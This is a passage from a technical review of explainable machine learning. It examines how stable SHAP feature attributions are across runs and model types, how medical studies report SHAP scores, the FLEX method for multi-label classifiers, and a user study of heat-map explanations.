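| Data set | Pairs of runs with different top three features |
|---|---|
| Income | 24% |
| Credit risk | 28% |
| Diabetes | 30% |
| Late payment | 49% |

In the late-payment data, even the top feature differed in 43% of pairs. These data have only ten features, so KernelSHAP could try all 1,024 combinations, and the variation probably came mainly from the choice of reference rows. Choosing the rows more carefully lowered the figure to 32%.

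The scores themselves changed very little. Hwang and colleagues also measured the ordinary distance between two lists of scores, and it almost never exceeded their reference level for random variation. But a tiny change can swap two features that score 0.031 and 0.030, and readers mostly look at the order.

Using K-means cluster centres instead of random rows makes repeated runs nearly identical, but it also changes the baseline. Hwang and colleagues compared both options with explanations that used all the training data as the baseline. For a decision tree on the late-payment data, the top three features differed from the full-data results in 89% of comparisons when they used cluster centres and in 6% when they used random rows. An explanation can therefore be very stable and still use a different baseline from the one the analyst intended.

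Confident predictions don't always have stable explanations. Explanations generally varied more for people with a predicted probability between 0.4 and 0.6 than for people above 0.9 or below 0.1, but in the late-payment data the opposite was true for several types of model. Only 6.7% of the people in those data fell seriously behind, so a confident prediction that someone will pay on time is close to the average prediction. The attributions therefore divide only a small difference among the features, and the ranking of these small scores changes easily.

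Retraining usually changed the explanations more than resampling did on the two smaller data sets, which have fewer than 1,000 people each. On the two larger ones, with about 45,000 people each, resampling changed them more. This is plausible, because chance has more influence on a model trained on a few hundred cases.

The experiment measures consistency, so a method that produced the same error every time would score well. The results are still a good reason to repeat a SHAP calculation before acting on it. One run for 9,000 people in the late-payment data took about 24 hours on a graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per person, so five runs for one refused applicant would take less than a minute.

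### Changing the type of model

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP scores of different types of model on 24 data sets. For each data set, it trained four tree-based models (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest) and a logistic regression, with three random seeds. It then selected the test cases for which all five models predicted the same class, on average 68% of the test cases, and calculated the rank correlation between the SHAP scores of each pair of models. This gave 93,510 comparisons.

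The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of all comparisons. At least one of the top three features differed in 76.8% of comparisons on 20 of the data sets.

One of the data sets concerns income. For 200 people about whom XGBoost and the logistic regression made the same prediction, XGBoost's main features were marital status, family relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's were education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would probably worry only about the logistic regression.

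However, only the models' predicted classes matched. One model may give a person a 51% chance of a high income and another 99%, and both then predict "high". Different scores therefore don't show that SHAP is wrong about either model. They could reflect differences in the models' probabilities, including those for the artificial inputs that SHAP creates.

Thackshanaramana also used different explainers for different types of model, TreeSHAP for the tree-based models and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression. TreeSHAP's default scale also differs between boosted trees and random forests, which might help explain why the random forest agreed less with the boosted models (about 0.6) than they did with one another (over 0.7). When Thackshanaramana repeated the comparison on five data sets with LIME, which treats every model alike, the gap between the two kinds of pair shrank from 0.261 to 0.078.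 LIME's use of a linear model may account for some of the drop, as Thackshanaramana suggests, but so may the switch to a single explainer. Running KernelSHAP on all five models, with the same scale and reference rows, would help to separate these two effects.

#### Retraining or model type?

Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to model type, not to chance in training. The main evidence is a control in which XGBoost, retrained on the same data with a new random seed, gave exactly the same rankings. The correlation between XGBoost and the logistic regression was only 0.369. But XGBoost's default settings use every row and column for every tree, so changing the seed has almost no effect. We would therefore expect the perfect correlation even if chance mattered a great deal for other models.

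A further comparison, which included neural networks, is more informative:

| Pair of models | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 |
| Tree-based and tree-based | 0.717 |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.525 |
| Neural and tree-based | 0.509 |
| Neural and linear | 0.509 |

The feature attributions of two neural networks agreed only slightly more than those of a linear model and a tree-based one. So retraining a neural network can change its attributions almost as much as switching to another type of model. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that this result doesn't fully fit the study's explanation.

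According to a theorem in that explanation, the gap comes from interactions between features and would not exist without them. This seems too strong. If both very low and very high blood pressure raise a patient's risk, a tree can learn this U-shaped effect but a logistic regression on the raw values can't, even if blood pressure interacts with no other feature.

All the tasks had two classes, so the study doesn't show how the columns for several classes would vary. Lin and Fukuyama compared a decision tree, XGBoost and a neural network on problems with more classes. In simulated data with three classes, where two of ten features mostly determined the class, those two ranked highest in all three models. On handwritten digits, the most important pixels differed between models. In the Alzheimer's data, the top feature was the same for all three models, but the ones after it differed. The neural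 network couldn't handle missing values, so Lin and Fukuyama could use it on only 737 of the 2,422 patients in that dataset, and some of the difference may come from the patients. Still, the pattern makes sense, since models have less room to differ when a few features carry most of the information.

### The same labels from different features

In *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons*, White (2026) tested a similar idea on multi-label classifiers, which can give one item several labels, such as "quiet" and "sad" for a song. These classifiers make a separate yes/no decision for each label, so there is no softmax and no shared amount to remove.

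White introduced FLEX, a method that describes how a classifier uses each label across a whole data set. It needs only the inputs and the predicted labels:

1. For each label, average the features of the items that received the label, and subtract the average for the items that did not. Call the result Δ.
2. Calculate a covariance matrix S, which records how the features vary together within the groups of items that received each label. All labels share this matrix.
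3. Calculate the weights for each label as w = (S + γI)⁻¹ Δ, where I is the identity matrix and γ is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable.

A positive weight counts for the label and a negative one against it. Sharing S helps with rare labels, which have too few examples for a reliable matrix of their own. On emails with 53 labels, FLEX matched the classifier's predictions much better with a shared matrix than with separate ones (0.994 against 0.814, on a scale where 0.5 is chance). White fitted and tested FLEX on the same items, so these figures measure how well it summarises known predictions, not how well it would forecast new ones.

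White trained six classifiers on five data sets of genes, proteins, music, images and emails. On average, two classifiers disagreed on 0.4% to 10.7% of their decisions, depending on the data set, but they often relied on different features. For one email label, the same word was the most important feature in all three classifiers whose internal workings White checked. For another label, a logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour classifier shared none of their 20 most important features.

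White expected classifiers to agree more on the important features when one feature dominates. To measure dominance, the study divided FLEX's largest weight for a label by the average weight. Disagreement fell as dominance rose in all five data sets, but the correlation was statistically significant only for the emails (−0.57) and the proteins (−0.55). The other three data sets had between 6 and 12 usable labels each, too few to tell whether dominance and disagreement are related in them.

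The low rates of disagreement are less impressive than they look, because most labels don't apply to most items and two classifiers can agree often just by both answering "no". In the music data, one classifier gave the label "happy" to 26 songs and another gave it to 58. White also measured importance using coefficients for the logistic regression and built-in importance scores for the random forest, so some of the apparent disagreement about features may come from the difference in measures. The theorem of Caraker and colleagues implies that correlated features would add to this disagreement.

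### How medical studies report SHAP scores

Readers of a published SHAP chart need to know the class, the scale and the baseline. *Interpretable Multiple-Instance Learning of Glomerular Pathomics and Subtype Ratios for eGFR Classification* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states all three. Its model uses images of kidney tissue from 162 patients to predict whether a measure of kidney function is below 60 or at least 60. A single column of SHAP scores, which is enough for two classes, explains the predicted probability of "at least 60", and the baseline is the set of validation patients.

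Shi and colleagues show one chart for patients whose kidney function was at least 60 and another for those below 60. Both charts explain the same output, so they can be compared, but a hurried reader could mistake the second for an explanation of the class "below 60" and get every sign wrong.

The scores also describe a simplified version of the prediction. For a typical patient, the model uses hundreds of glomeruli, the kidney's tiny filters, but SHAP explains its response to a single averaged glomerulus. Shi and colleagues say that the scores are therefore not an exact breakdown of the model's decision, and that they aren't evidence of causes. The inputs also include the shares of five types of glomerulus, which must add up to 100%. KernelSHAP doesn't enforce this constraint, so it can test the model on a kidney with 70% healthy filters and 60% scarred ones.

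Four other medical studies show how much depends on the details:

- *Machine Learning–Based Detection of Prophylactic Indication Mentions for Stress-Related Mucosal Disease* explains the log-odds of the positive class, which here means that a doctor's note mentions a reason for preventive treatment of damage to the stomach lining. Of the ten words with the highest scores, only two directly matched the medical guideline, and the researchers suspected that "meniscus injury" was an artefact. Comparing words with a guideline tests whether the explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful.
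- *HepDecide*, a prototype decision aid for liver disease, shows the five features with the largest scores for each patient. The scores explain the models before calibration, the step that adjusts predicted probabilities to match how often the disease occurs. If a doctor sees a calibrated risk next to these scores, the two won't add up.
- *Development and validation of a prediction model for infection*, on chronic wounds, calculates SHAP scores as log-odds and converts them to probabilities when needed. Only the total can be converted exactly. Suppose the baseline risk is 50% and two features each add 2 to the log-odds. Converted separately, each raises the risk by 38 percentage points, but together they raise it by only 48.
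- *Glial biomarkers improve classification of cognitive impairment* describes negative scores as a protective effect. A negative score means that the model considers impairment less likely, which doesn't show that the biomarker protects anyone.

#### A comparison between three classes

The Alzheimer's data are a better test of per-class scores because the patients fall into three classes. Lin and Fukuyama used XGBoost's SHAP scores to sort the patients into groups, two of which contained people with Alzheimer's disease. They then compared the average SHAP scores for two memory and thinking tests. Their table doesn't label the scale, but one score is −2.03. A feature can't change a probability by more than 1, so the scores must be logits.

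Lin and Fukuyama conclude that the Clinical Dementia Rating matters more in group 6 and the Mini-Mental State Examination matters more in group 1. The scores for "Alzheimer's" support this, but subtracting the columns for the other classes gives a more complicated answer:

| Test and comparison | Group 1 | Group 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia Rating, Alzheimer's alone | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Dementia Rating, Alzheimer's over normal | 2.61 | 3.00 |
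| Dementia Rating, Alzheimer's over mild impairment | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Mini-Mental, Alzheimer's alone | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| Mini-Mental, Alzheimer's over normal | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| Mini-Mental, Alzheimer's over mild impairment | 1.71 | 0.33 |

The conclusion about the Mini-Mental test holds in every row. The conclusion about the Dementia Rating holds when the alternative is normal cognition but reverses when the alternative is mild impairment. In group 6, a large part of the Dementia Rating's score is evidence of impairment in general, which also raises the logit for mild impairment.

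Lin and Fukuyama hypothesize that treatments aimed at the abilities measured by the Dementia Rating might work better in group 6. The scores provide little support for this, even if the difference between the groups is real, because both tests measure symptoms and a model's reliance on a test doesn't show which treatment would help.

#### Reviews of published studies

Reviews cover many studies, but they mostly report how often researchers use explanations and what form they take. According to *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, only 16 of 169 studies of chronic kidney disease reported any method of explanation, and seven of those used SHAP. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* found explanations in 64 studies of sepsis in intensive care. SHAP was again the most common method, but most studies gave a single global ranking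 of features for all patients, and few connected it to a treatment decision. *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections* also found incomplete information and mostly global rankings.

Outside medicine, *Rule of Thumb* (2026) identified 56 papers that used explanations for scientific discovery, 39 of which used SHAP. It used "SHAP" as a search term, so the true share using SHAP may be lower.

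A single ranking of features is a poor summary of a model with several classes. It usually averages the absolute values of the scores, which removes their signs. When the scores are computed on logits, the order can also depend on a part of the scores that is the same for every class and doesn't affect the predictions.

*Stage-Stratified Explainable Machine Learning Identifies a Reproducible Transcriptomic Classifier* points out that earlier SHAP studies of colorectal cancer gave only one ranking averaged over all patients, and argues for separate rankings by tumour stage. These would show which features matter among patients at each stage, but showing what makes the model predict one stage over another requires scores for each class.

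### What readers learn from heat maps

Even a correct explanation can mislead people if they can't interpret it. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 950 online participants, 50 in each of 19 studies. Most of the studies used photographs of birds without the species names, so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

The study tested four methods. Two of them, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce heat maps. BagNet is a network that scores small patches of an image separately and adds up the scores, so each class's map sums exactly to that class's score. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of a photograph to examples from the training data.

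In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. For the bird photographs, the results were:

| Method | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

With every method, participants believed most of the wrong predictions, which Kim and colleagues call confirmation bias. However, the experiment had no comparison group without explanations, so it doesn't show how much of the trust came from the explanations rather than a general tendency to believe the model.

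In the second task, participants saw explanations for four classes and picked the one they thought was correct. For the heat maps, they also guessed which class the model had predicted. Guessing at random would succeed 25% of the time:

| Task | Grad-CAM | BagNet |
|---|---|---|
| Find the correct class, model right | 71.2% | 45.6% |
| Find the correct class, model wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| Find the predicted class, model right | 69.2% | 50.4% |
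| Find the predicted class, model wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% |

When the model was wrong, people with Grad-CAM maps identified its prediction about twice as often as chance, but identified the correct bird hardly more often than chance. The maps gave them some information about what the model had predicted and almost none about whether it was right. This isn't necessarily a fault in the maps, since a faithful map of a mistaken prediction shows what led to the mistake, which may look reasonable to someone who doesn't know the birds.

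The BagNet result is more worrying for per-class attributions. BagNet's maps are exact, and the predicted class is the one whose map has the highest total, so printing the four totals next to the maps would have made the task trivial. Without the totals, participants found the predicted class only half the time when the model was right, and only slightly more often than chance when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that the maps for the leading classes look too similar for people to tell apart.

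Comparing success rates on the two tasks can't show whether seeing several classes helps, because the first task asks for a yes or no and the second for a choice among four. A proper test would give two groups the same predictions and the same question, but show one group a single map and the other several. A third group could see a contrastive map.

The participants were also not experts. A radiologist who knows what pneumonia looks like might notice that a map marks the wrong part of an X-ray, so explanations meant for experts need testing with experts. Such tests are needed even when people like the explanations, because people can value explanations that hardly help them. Explanations barely helped HIVE's participants to spot errors, yet on average they would give up a model with explanations for one without them only if it was at least 6 percentage points more accurate, or 11 points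 where mistakes would be dangerous. Testing ordinary readers is cheap. One of the Grad-CAM studies had 50 participants and cost $70.
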